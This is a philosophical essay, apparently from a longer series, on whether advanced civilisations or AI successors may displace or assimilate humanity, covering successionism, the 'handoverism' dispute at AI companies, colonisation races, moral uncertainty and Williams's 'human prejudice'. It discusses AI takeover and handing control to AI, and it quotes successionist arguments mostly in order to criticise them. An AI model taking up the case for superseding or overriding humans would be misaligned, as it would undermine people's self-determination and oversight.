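Even if displacement were inevitable, people would still have plenty to decide. A doctor who cannot save a patient can relieve her pain, respect her wishes and avoid shortening her life. Delaying the displacement of eight billion people by ten years would give them 80 billion years of life on their own terms. It would also matter whether people kept enough to live on and what their successors were like. Patel compares shaping those successors to raising children, since parents can't dictate their children's careers but can teach them to be honest and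 to refuse to do harm.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, describes a common way people lose sight of these choices. They defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, then act as though they had shown that whatever form is likely if we do nothing will be good.

The visitors cannot use this concession, because when they say that humanity will be assimilated in ten years, they are reporting what they intend to do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The second premise may be true, but the kidnapper is the one making it true, so he can hardly use it to justify his demand. Similarly, the visitors can say that assimilation is inevitable for us, but they could choose not to carry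 it out.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The visitors might say that if they don't absorb us, another civilisation will. People who build AI often say something similar. In the essay "The future of AI is already written", Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil claim that our only real choice is to hasten the technological revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

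The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits descend on a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate, which holds 100 beans. Some of the bandits feel guilty, so the following week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny share of a large harm as a tiny part of that harm rather than as nothing. An engineer who is one of 10,000 people on a project cannot excuse herself by pointing out how small her part is.

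A different excuse is that someone else would take the bean anyway. Whether this excuse works depends on how likely that is. Suppose a company asks Dana, an engineer, to run a project that will force 10,000 people off their land. If she refuses, the company may hire someone else who will do exactly the same, or it may have to drop the project. She may also think she could run it more humanely and let 1,000 of the people stay.

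| Chance that someone else does it | Expected number displaced if Dana refuses | Effect of accepting, if she does the job like anyone else | Effect of accepting, if she can spare 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 more | 4,000 more |
| 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 more | 1,000 more |
| 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 more | none |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 more | 900 fewer |
| 100% | 10,000 | none | 1,000 fewer |

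If Dana were 80% replaceable, she could truthfully say that someone else would probably do the job. She would still be responsible for an expected 2,000 displacements, and few people would say that makes no difference. Her plan to do the job humanely is a better excuse, but it works only if she is more than 90% replaceable and right about her own influence. People who want a well-paid job have a motive to overestimate both their replaceability and their influence.

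How replaceable an engineer is also depends on other people's choices. Suppose 99 other engineers could do the job. If each independently has a 10% chance of being willing, the company is practically certain to find someone. If each has only a 1% chance, the company's chance falls to about 63%. Engineers can therefore become much harder to replace when others in their profession also refuse such work, and the claim that someone else will do it becomes true when everyone repeats it. If Dana refuses publicly and persuades a few colleagues, she may achieve more than the table shows.

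When replacement is certain and refusing has no further effects, a consequentialist has to accept the excuse, but someone who believes in side constraints does not. If a gang has a second gunman waiting, the first still commits murder when he shoots, even though the victim would have died a minute later. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Critics find this self-regarding, since his refusal to lie does not help anyone the lies hurt. But the victim has a claim against each gunman that he not shoot her, and the second gunman's presence does not cancel her claim against the first.

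Even if a more ruthless civilisation is on its way, the visitors could warn or defend us rather than assimilate or displace us. If our safety were their reason for coming, they would surely consider warning or defending us first.

### Why people find succession attractive

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why successionism is spreading, whether or not it is true. He starts with the discomfort of people who build AI, who usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine machines making human achievements pointless, and frightening to imagine everyone dying. These fears are hard to reconcile with the belief, which many builders grew up with, that technology makes life better. Ideas that remove this tension tend to spread, and successionism removes it very well because it lets builders believe that they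 are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good.

Kulveit thinks people assemble such ideologies from whatever ideas are available. They might combine disgust at human cruelty with the idea that AIs are our children, and extend the fight against prejudice so that preferring humans looks like bigotry. Samuel heard some of these ideas at a 2025 symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

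None of this refutes successionism, because people can believe something true for the comfort it gives them. Kulveit does not claim otherwise. He says he considers the view false and dangerous, but gives most of his reasons in an appendix. One reader complained that psychologising opponents before answering them is bad form, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about that group.

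His account does affect how much we should trust the believers. If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it is good, just as Mira's approval is weak evidence when the visitors have written her preferences. We would then have to judge their arguments on their merits and give no extra weight to the fact that insiders find them convincing.

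### The quarrel over "handoverism"

A related view got the name "handoverism" in late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should", hand control of its future to AI. The definition combines a prediction with a recommendation, and people on both sides of the dispute have moved between the two. Most handoverists accept the displacement of humans from power, but they are not successionists, since they want humans to survive and live well.

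The employee Teslo quotes only predicts this outcome. He would prefer another but sees no way to get one. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom she also quotes, recommends that if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned with our values, we let it choose its own direction and humanity's, even if we were perfectly able to keep control. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

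In November the news site Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humans would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks we should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if it is true. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from narrower tasks, such as driving a car or designing a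 cancer drug, which he is often happy to leave to AI.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches everything else Amodei has said in public. But he also thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, have no better idea, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that a solution will appear. He knows of only one alternative that would not be at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

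Amodei and Mowshowitz could both be right, since Amodei is saying what should happen and Mowshowitz is saying what will happen on our present course. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" made a similar point when he wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle". He said that organisations that give more of themselves over to AI have done better, so they end up bringing handoff closer whatever their original goals.

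Much of the disagreement concerns the claim that if we build minds far more capable than ours, we will not stay in charge of them. This may well be true, but people who accept it often go on to say simply that we will not stay in charge, as though we had already built such minds. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wants companies to reconsider whether superintelligence has to come at all, instead of asking only how to make it safe. He also predicts that superintelligence "is arriving", and his own company is trying to build it. If the claim about losing control is true, it is a reason for companies like his to stop.

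## Whether expansion requires ruthlessness

The visitors might admit that nothing forces them to take the Earth but say that their civilisation has to keep growing. They would need to show both that expansion is valuable enough to excuse serious harm and that they cannot expand nearly as well without causing it. People who make this argument usually focus on the value of expansion and say very little about whether it could be less harmful.

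### Lives lost every second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonisation. Nearly all starlight goes unused, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With technology engineers have already sketched, one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means some 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second.

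His lower estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, so it doesn't depend on simulated minds being conscious. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Numbers like these seem to justify almost anything. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of one chapter of Bostrom's later book, gives his estimate that the resources we might eventually reach could support 10⁵⁸ human lives. If killing all eight billion of us raised a civilisation's chance of using those resources by one part in 10⁴⁸, the expected gain would be ten billion lives. That is more than the number killed, so a total utilitarian would have to approve.

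Bostrom himself concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can probably delay colonisation only by years or decades, so starting late wastes much less than never starting. He estimates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use that phrase for the loss from failing to expand rather than from expanding late.

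On this argument, the visitors have no good reason to hurry. If reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, then waiting another ten thousand years for our agreement would be only as bad as adding a thousandth of a percentage point of risk. The loss would be smaller still if they settled other stars in the meantime. A utilitarian also wouldn't consider a star wasted if its energy already supported somebody else's happy civilisation. But putting safety first would not protect us if the visitors thought we were dangerous, because they could then count killing us as a safety measure.

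Speed matters more on a person-affecting view. People alive now gain from colonisation only if they live to see it, so Bostrom thought that someone with this view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to this trade-off and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The AI researcher Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. Whoever is right, the existing people in these models gain from better technology. The visitors already have that technology, and one more planet would do little to keep the visitors alive.

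### The right of the higher over the lower

In C. S. Lewis's novel *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), the villain, a physicist named Weston, makes an older form of the argument. He travels to Mars and tells its ruler, the Oyarsa, that humans may supersede the Martians by "the right of the higher over the lower". As evidence that humans are higher, he compares the Martians' huts and stone-age weapons with human science, law and fast transport. He adds that "Life is greater than any system of morality", since life did not get from the amoeba to civilised man by respecting taboos. He expects our descendants to spread from planet to planet until they live wherever life is possible.

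Weston speaks the Martian language badly, so Ransom, whom he has kidnapped, has to translate. The Martians have no words for most of Weston's abstractions, and in Ransom's version Weston simply claims that it would not be wicked for our people to kill all of theirs.

The Oyarsa asks what Weston is trying to preserve and concludes that he loves only the seed, the bare line of descent. Weston accepts that our descendants may need very different bodies on other worlds, so he isn't trying to preserve the human body. Nor can he be trying to preserve intelligence, since the Martians have that too. And he cares little for individual humans, having brought Ransom to Mars as a sacrifice. The Oyarsa's conclusion seems right, and it undermines Weston's appeal to Life, because Martians are alive and life as a whole gains nothing when one species replaces another.

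The biologist J. B. S. Haldane attacked Lewis's science fiction in a 1946 essay, "Auld Hornie, F.R.S." (Auld Hornie is a Scottish name for the devil, and F.R.S. stands for Fellow of the Royal Society.) He accused Lewis of slandering scientists and of teaching that applying science to human affairs can only lead to hell. In a reply published after his death, Lewis said he was attacking an outlook rather than a profession. That outlook holds that our highest duty is to perpetuate the species, even if we have to strip it of pity, happiness and freedom to make it fit to survive.

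Lewis thought he saw this outlook in Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927), in which humans breed a new race to settle Venus. But Haldane compared that race to an ant-heap, and said his ideal lay somewhere between it and a people who cared only about individual happiness. Haldane was right that nothing in science recommends Weston's programme, but Lewis's worry doesn't depend on who holds the view. If a civilisation can spread only by giving up what made it worth spreading, its expansion is a failure even by its own standards.

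Unlike Weston, the humans in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a fictional history of the next two billion years, are in immediate danger. The Moon is falling towards the Earth, and the species Stapledon calls the Fifth Men can escape only to Venus. They begin breaking up the water of its oceans to make air, and discover intelligent creatures living in the depths. The creatures attack the machinery, and the Fifth Men try to communicate with them but fail. The Fifth Men exterminate them, after telling themselves that the natives are less developed and that the radioactive elements they live on are running out anyway. Afterwards they swing between self-disgust and grim elation.

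This is about as good an excuse as a conqueror could have. Even so, the case resembles the old puzzle of two shipwrecked sailors and a plank that can hold only one. We would not blame a sailor for clinging to a plank he had already reached, but most of us would condemn a second sailor who pushed him off it. The Venusians were already living on Venus, so we might pity the Fifth Men and still think they had no right to take it from them. The refuge is also temporary, since the Fifth Men's descendants have to abandon Venus for Neptune.

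### Racing for the frontier

A civilisation that cares nothing for Weston's ideals might still fear that a more ruthless rival will outgrow it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents an economic model of this competition. Colonists launch probes, called seeds, towards "oases" such as stars. A seed that survives the journey starts a colony, which grows and launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

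Suppose some colonists at the front stay behind to build beautiful cities, while others launch their seeds as soon as they can. The hasty colonists reach the next stars first, and their descendants inherit their haste. After enough generations, everyone at the front values whatever keeps them there. Growth is frantic and mostly futile, because on average only one of the seeds launched from each star survives to colonise another. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

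A small difference in growth is enough to reverse a large lead. Suppose a ruthless lineage starts with 1% of all resources and grows by 2% per period, while a gentle one starts with 99% and grows by 1%. The gentle lineage is 99 times larger at first, but the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.02/1.01 each period. They are level after *n* periods, where

(1.02/1.01)ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 466.

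After another 466 periods, the ruthless lineage has the 99%.

In Hanson's model, however, selection favors fast colonists, who need not be cruel. Colonists in a race would lose time if they stopped to fight for an inhabited planet or convert its people. Hanson even suggests that a wave of colonists may have passed this way long ago and left our solar system untouched because other places supported faster growth. That is little comfort, because they would have spared us only out of indifference, and would have consumed the Earth if doing so had helped them expand faster.

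The model also needs many generations of colonists who act independently. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how greedily our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In 1998, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between rival regions, so that the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long.

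There may also be too few generations for selection to have much effect. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with settlement over very long distances, which takes far fewer steps. *Relativistic Colonization* reports a claim by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, the civilisation that launched the probes could decide at the start how all of them would behave.

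Competition is an unusually weak excuse for the visitors in the opening case. Long ago they merged into a single mind, so they have no hasty faction that will outrun the rest. They could still worry about losing to another civilisation, but they would have to show that sparing us would make them lose.

### What restraint costs

Whether they would lose depends on the kind of restraint. A civilisation whose rules slow its growth a little in every period falls further and further behind an unrestrained rival, but one that only sets aside land once, at the start, stays behind by the same share. The table compares each case with an unrestrained rival that grows at 2%.

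| Periods elapsed | Size relative to the rival, growing at 1.9% | Size relative to the rival, after setting aside 0.01% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.99% |

If a period is a year, the civilisation with the reserve reaches any given size less than two days after its rival. The reserve in this example equals the share that humans keep under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

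Setting aside 0.01% of each period's growth lowers the growth rate from 2% to 1.9998%. The loss compounds, but after 1,000 periods the civilisation is still only about 0.2% smaller than it would have been. The loss cannot compound indefinitely, because the growth cannot continue indefinitely. At 2%, a civilisation that started with one star would have ten trillion in about 1,500 periods, and a real one would have to slow down much sooner because its ships cannot travel faster than light.

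Carl Shulman makes a related argument on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty region at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts need not win, because the Eudaimonians can also spread at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

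The Eudaimonians need to carry only an instruction to do so. A probe must already hold an enormous amount of information about navigation and how to build more probes, and it also needs engines, fuel and protection against impacts. Shulman estimates that the extra instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a gap far smaller than the differences chance would cause. In an infinite universe even this gap would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones, but the universe is expanding, so only a limited number of galaxies are within reach.

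Shulman also thinks the instruction would survive the journey, since computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than living things can. A comment that appears to be Hanson's accepts much of the argument but adds that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader worries that if the probes are sentient, each one that runs out of energy might feel as though it were starving. Shulman replies that probes would have little room for computation, so the happy lives at the end would probably outweigh any suffering the probes felt.

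His argument doesn't quite show that the Eudaimonians could be kind to people they met on the way without falling behind. They can postpone using an empty star, because it will still be there later, but they cannot exterminate a people now and spare them later, so they would have to leave inhabited systems alone during the race.

Skipping inhabited systems would also sacrifice very little. The instruction to skip them takes only a few more lines of data, so the main loss is the systems themselves. By Bostrom's count, giving up one star in the Virgo Supercluster means losing one part in ten trillion. If the stars could support life for ten billion years, a total utilitarian should regard this as no worse than starting the whole project nine hours late. The loss grows with the number of inhabited systems, but it reaches 0.01% only if one star in every 10,000 has inhabitants. Giving up a crucial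 fuel depot would be a greater loss than giving up an average star, though it would be an odd coincidence if our system were such a depot.

So expansion does not require ruthlessness, at least if inhabited systems are rare. A strict welfare maximiser can accept this and still want our system. On Bostrom's figures, the Sun could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, more than a thousand trillion for every human now alive. Even if that is a tiny share of a much larger total, it still adds to the welfare the maximiser wants to increase.

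### Clearing people away

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that utilitarians have something in common with "Clippy", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A utilitarian with enough power would also clear existing people away, because their atoms could go into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. People usually object to Clippy's goal because paperclips are worthless, but aiming at friendship or beauty would not solve the problem, since human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce those either.

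Carlsmith thinks that decent people, besides having different tastes from Clippy, give some weight to what others want simply because others want it. He describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society practises something like factory farming. Fridman would want to change that society, but agrees he would not slaughter all the aliens to escape.

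Carlsmith favours the liberal idea of boundaries, within which people may live in ways that others think wasteful. He does not conclude that we should do whatever others want, since that would mean serving sadists too. To test the idea of boundaries, he imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and keep stacks of them in their garages. Their neighbours may find this a strange use of money, but it is no more their business than stamp collecting would be.

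Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and grow rich through honest trade until they control most of the resources of the future. Everybody else keeps a safe and ample backyard, and the distant galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs in kind from killing people and taking what they have. He compares it to two countries racing to settle empty territory, rather than one invading the other. We may compete hard in such a race, but our rivals' bad taste does not give us the same grounds for violence that an invasion would.

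By this standard, the visitors may race us for empty galaxies, because hoping to use a galaxy one day does not make it ours. But they may not take the planet we live on just because they could use it better. Carlsmith allows outsiders to cross a boundary to stop child abuse or genocide, since those acts violate the victims' boundaries. He would therefore have some sympathy with humans who rescued the Babyeaters' children, but none with visitors who intervened only because they found our lives inefficient.

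Deciding where the boundaries lie is much harder. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and admits that the philosophy of property is full of such problems. If a people owns only what it uses now, the visitors could take every other object in the solar system and leave us no room to grow. But if a people owns whatever its descendants might use, a single village could claim the galaxy. A reasonable boundary for humanity presumably includes more than the Earth and much less than the Milky Way, but I know of no theory that specifies exactly how much.

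Respecting boundaries also has practical benefits. People who feel secure in what they have spend less on defending it, and tolerant societies attract talent. Carlsmith mentions that many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis, which is some evidence that the ruthless do not always win. But those scientists were able to leave and had useful skills, and the visitors do not need our scientists. A civilisation that far ahead of everyone it has met would need other reasons to hold back.

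### Being unsure what is right

One such reason is that the visitors could be wrong about morality. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks why we should expect our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, to be better at finding moral truths than the average advanced civilisation. The visitors should ask the same about themselves. Bostrom also suggests that a civilisation could keep its options open until it knows more.

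If the visitors spare us, they can reverse that decision later. Suppose they leave our system alone for a million years and then become convinced that they should have taken it. They will have lost the use of one star in ten trillion for a ten-thousandth of its useful life. If they exterminate us and then become convinced that it was wrong, they cannot undo it. Absorbing our minds would be just as irreversible unless they could separate people again.

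But moral uncertainty does not always favour the weak. Suppose the visitors give total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being true, and otherwise accept a theory on which each killing is as bad as failing to create a trillion happy lives. Eight billion killings would then count as 8 × 10²¹ lives, while the 10²⁵ minds that our star could support would count as 10²³ after the 1% discount. If the visitors weight each theory's values by its probability and add the results, they will follow total utilitarianism because its numbers are larger, though they are 99% sure that it is false.

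An alternative is a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and the delegates bargain. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the person-affecting stance as a possible caucus in such a parliament, not as the view he would endorse all things considered. Utilitarian delegates would probably trade one star in ten trillion for votes on something that mattered more to them. The case for restraint is therefore fairly strong under this kind of bargaining, but weak if the theory on which the most is at stake always prevails.

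### Meeting someone stronger

The visitors might also hold back because they may not be the strongest civilisation around. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, which might include much older civilisations, beings running our world as a simulation, or God. He thinks such a host probably exists, although he is far from certain that the observable universe contains any aliens. If the host's members share norms, weaker civilisations have a prudential reason to follow those norms.

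Bostrom is mainly advising humans who might build a superintelligence, but his examples apply at least as well to the visitors. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A guest should also follow the rules of the house, and the visitors are guests on Earth. But we do not know whether cosmic norms would protect weaker civilisations in this way. Bostrom says that more powerful civilisations might have more votes, and he warns newcomers against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to them.

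In *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a story on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines how a norm that protects the weak might arise. Billions of years ago, a superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up and calculates that it is almost certainly not the oldest in the universe. It expects an older one to destroy it, so it simulates this "Older Brother" to negotiate a surrender. The Older Brother says it is frightened too, because when it woke up it also thought there must be someone older. Each would be safer if all followed the rule that the stronger spares the weaker. They could blend their values, or the stronger could leave the weaker its own star system.

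The Older Brother also asks 9-tsiak to spare any biological species that might one day build a superintelligence, since it could never have existed if someone had wiped out the species that built it. 9-tsiak objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage. The Older Brother replies that if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not made this promise. 9-tsiak agrees, and also promises to hide its engineering works from younger species. In 2114 a man on Earth asks a machine why no aliens ever came, and learns that the machine had kept them away billions of years before it was built.

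The agreement would protect humans, but readers of Slate Star Codex found weaknesses in it. One pointed out that an existing superintelligence cannot lose its past. It could make peace with its equals and conquer every species that had not yet built a rival superintelligence, which would also prevent new competitors. The Older Brother's threat would not deter it if it expected nobody to punish it for this.

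Another reader observed that the bargain appeals only to someone who values each extra unit of resources less than the last. A being that values every galaxy equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to the certainty of half of it. But Bostrom notes that most humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

Leaving aside attitudes to risk, we can state roughly when restraint pays. Let *c* be the share of its future that a civilisation gives up by sparing weaker populations, and *p* the chance that it later meets someone stronger. Let *d* be how much its restraint raises the chance that the stronger party spares it in turn. If it would otherwise lose everything, restraint pays when

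*p* × *d* > *c*.

For a single inhabited system, *c* is about one in ten trillion. Suppose the visitors think there is one chance in a thousand of meeting someone stronger, and that sparing us would improve their prospects with that party by one in a million. The expected benefit is then one in a billion, which is 10,000 times *c*. If sparing us meant giving up 0.01% of everything, that benefit would be far too small to justify it. Even if the chance of meeting someone stronger were 10%, sparing us would have to improve their prospects by more than 0.1 percentage points.

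The weak point is *d*, because the stronger party may not care how the visitors behaved. It may never learn what happened here, or it may want their stars regardless. It might even prefer civilisations that remove potential rivals, which would make *d* negative. If the visitors believe that every advanced civilisation absorbs the weak, as they do, they have little reason to expect mercy in return for showing it.

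One possible reply doesn't depend on reward. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes the idea that civilisations which never communicate might still cooperate because they reason alike. If the visitors decide to spare us, their decision is some evidence that stronger civilisations with similar minds are also sparing those below them. The more alike they are, the stronger the evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone should choose an action because it would be good evidence of something they do not cause, and very different minds might not reason alike.

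*What can we say about the cosmic host* also distinguishes norms, which members of a group uphold because they expect one another to comply, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. If the visitors spared us only to please a possible master, they would stop once they no longer feared one. Bostrom warns that some prudential reasons depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might lose. For example, the visitors could search every galaxy within reach, find nobody stronger, and then return to take the Earth.

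## Whether the less advanced may side with their own kind

Even if the visitors would make better use of the Earth than we do, we might still be entitled to take the human side simply because it is ours. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. His opponents call such loyalty speciesism and compare it to racism.

### Mattering to ourselves

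Renaissance thinkers disagreed about whether humans were splendid or wretchedly sinful, but nearly all assumed that God or the universe took a special interest in us. Williams thought that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe still half believe this. They think our lives have failed a test of cosmic significance, but there is no such test, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or fail to matter. Humans can still be "more important to us", which does not imply that we rank above anyone else.

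Williams's critics also object that a preference needs a reason, and that "she's one of us" is no better than "because he's white". Williams replied that racists and sexists have seldom relied on such bare statements, and that when they had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the minds or morals of the people they excluded. But we send help to a burning building as soon as we hear that human beings are inside, without asking what is so good about humans. Williams doubted that a further reason, such as our languages and technology, would help, because the variety of insects is just as astonishing. To say that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to do so would bring back the cosmic point of view.

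If Williams is right, the visitors cannot be more important than us in any absolute sense. But we could not tell them that they had overlooked our true importance either, because we would be important only to ourselves and to anyone else who happened to care. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, adds the objection that people who deny that humans matter more also speak from a human point of view. The lack of any other point of view therefore does not settle who is right, and we still have to work out which group loyalties are acceptable.

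### Aliens who mean well

Williams tested loyalty to humanity by imagining aliens whose judgement we would have to respect. In one version they are kind and reasonable, and have far more experience than we do in running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and "some of our cultural and other peculiarities". In a harsher version, equally benevolent aliens study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us.

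Williams wanted to know what someone who rejects loyalty to the species could say if wise aliens reached either conclusion, though he did not claim that they would. She might join the aliens on principle. If she felt reluctant, she would have to wonder whether her reluctance was "just another self-serving prejudice". Williams thought that the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, asks this about malevolent aliens who attack the Earth. That makes the question too easy, because anyone can oppose attackers for doing wrong, whereas Williams's aliens might be right.

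Williams compared humans in this position to an ethnic or cultural group resisting another group that "claims to dominate or assimilate them". Such a group does not usually think it must prove its way of life superior before defending it. Indigenous parents in Canada who resisted the residential schools did not need to show that their languages were better than English. Williams thought that loyalty to one's species is the same sort of thing on a larger scale, so it is an ethical idea we already understand. But people have done terrible things out of group loyalty. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) quotes Williams acknowledging the "coercive rhetoric, the lies about difference, and the sheer violence" that often go with it.

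### The replies of Savulescu and Singer

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu wrote a reply to Williams subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" He thinks moral status depends on being a person, which means having capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. He considers species membership arbitrary because it depends only on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably would not mind, and infers that we never cared about species.

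He also argues that a racist could treat race exactly as Williams treats humanity, as a basic reason that needs no support. This seems correct, since a man who dropped every false claim about other races and said only that he cared more about white people would still be a racist. So loyalty to humans cannot be acceptable just because it doesn't rely on bad excuses, though Grau points out that Williams never said it was.

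Savulescu thinks that if aliens tried to kill us for the sake of a better world, self-interest could justify resisting them. Morality might require a soldier to die for his country, yet he might still have most reason to desert. But Savulescu also leans towards the view that moral status rises with mental capacity, and concludes that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

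Self-interest is a poor basis for resistance because it gives only the people under threat a reason to resist. If the hive in *Pluribus* promised to leave Carol Sturka alone for good, self-interest would give her little reason to help the other immune people. The more advanced beings could also appeal to their own self-interest.

The philosopher Peter Singer, Williams's main target, answered more directly, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing us. But if there really were none, he said, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict.

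Singer's answer is consistent, but it leaves open which side is in the right, and a utilitarian might find that the aliens are. Someone who believes that all persons have rights can say that nobody may kill people or rewrite their minds without their consent, whatever species anyone belongs to. That principle lets her join the human resistance without favoring her own species. This makes Williams's challenge much harder for utilitarians than for other people who reject speciesism.

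### What "human" means

Grau answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing the biologist's idea of a species from the ordinary idea of a human being. For thousands of years before anybody knew about genes, people recognised one another as human, that is, as members of a kind with a shared form of life. The silicon people in Savulescu's example would be human in this sense, because we have lived among them all along. So we can be indifferent to their chemistry and still care who is human.

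This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary of humanity less useful against newcomers. If living a human life is what counts, visitors who settled here, learned our languages and married our children might eventually become human, and posthumans who had gradually altered themselves might never have stopped being human.

The philosopher Cora Diamond noticed that we do not eat our dead, a practice that is difficult to explain without some idea of humanity. A corpse cannot feel or reason, so a theory that values only sentience or rationality gives us no direct reason to treat a dead person differently from a dead cow. McMahan has acknowledged that such customs are hard to justify on his view, which judges individuals by their own properties. He asks whether this counts against the view or against the customs.

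Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that Singer and McMahan misunderstand Williams's essay, which she connects with his broader criticisms of moral theory. Williams doubted that a theory could stand outside human life and tell us which of our attachments to keep. If she is right, it is a mistake to read him as proposing a rival principle, such as "always prefer humans", and to look for counterexamples to it. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams, against Savulescu, and tries to explain why accounts like Williams's seem so misguided to transhumanists.

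Grau's strongest complaint is that Savulescu quotes the assimilation version of the alien case but passes over it. Savulescu writes as though the painless treatment would remove only our prejudice in favour of our own species, apparently sees nothing wrong with that, and moves on to aliens who want to destroy us. Grau reads the case differently. He thinks the assimilating aliens would remove any part of human life that made us too independent, which might include our religions, our national loyalties and our habit of arguing with experts.

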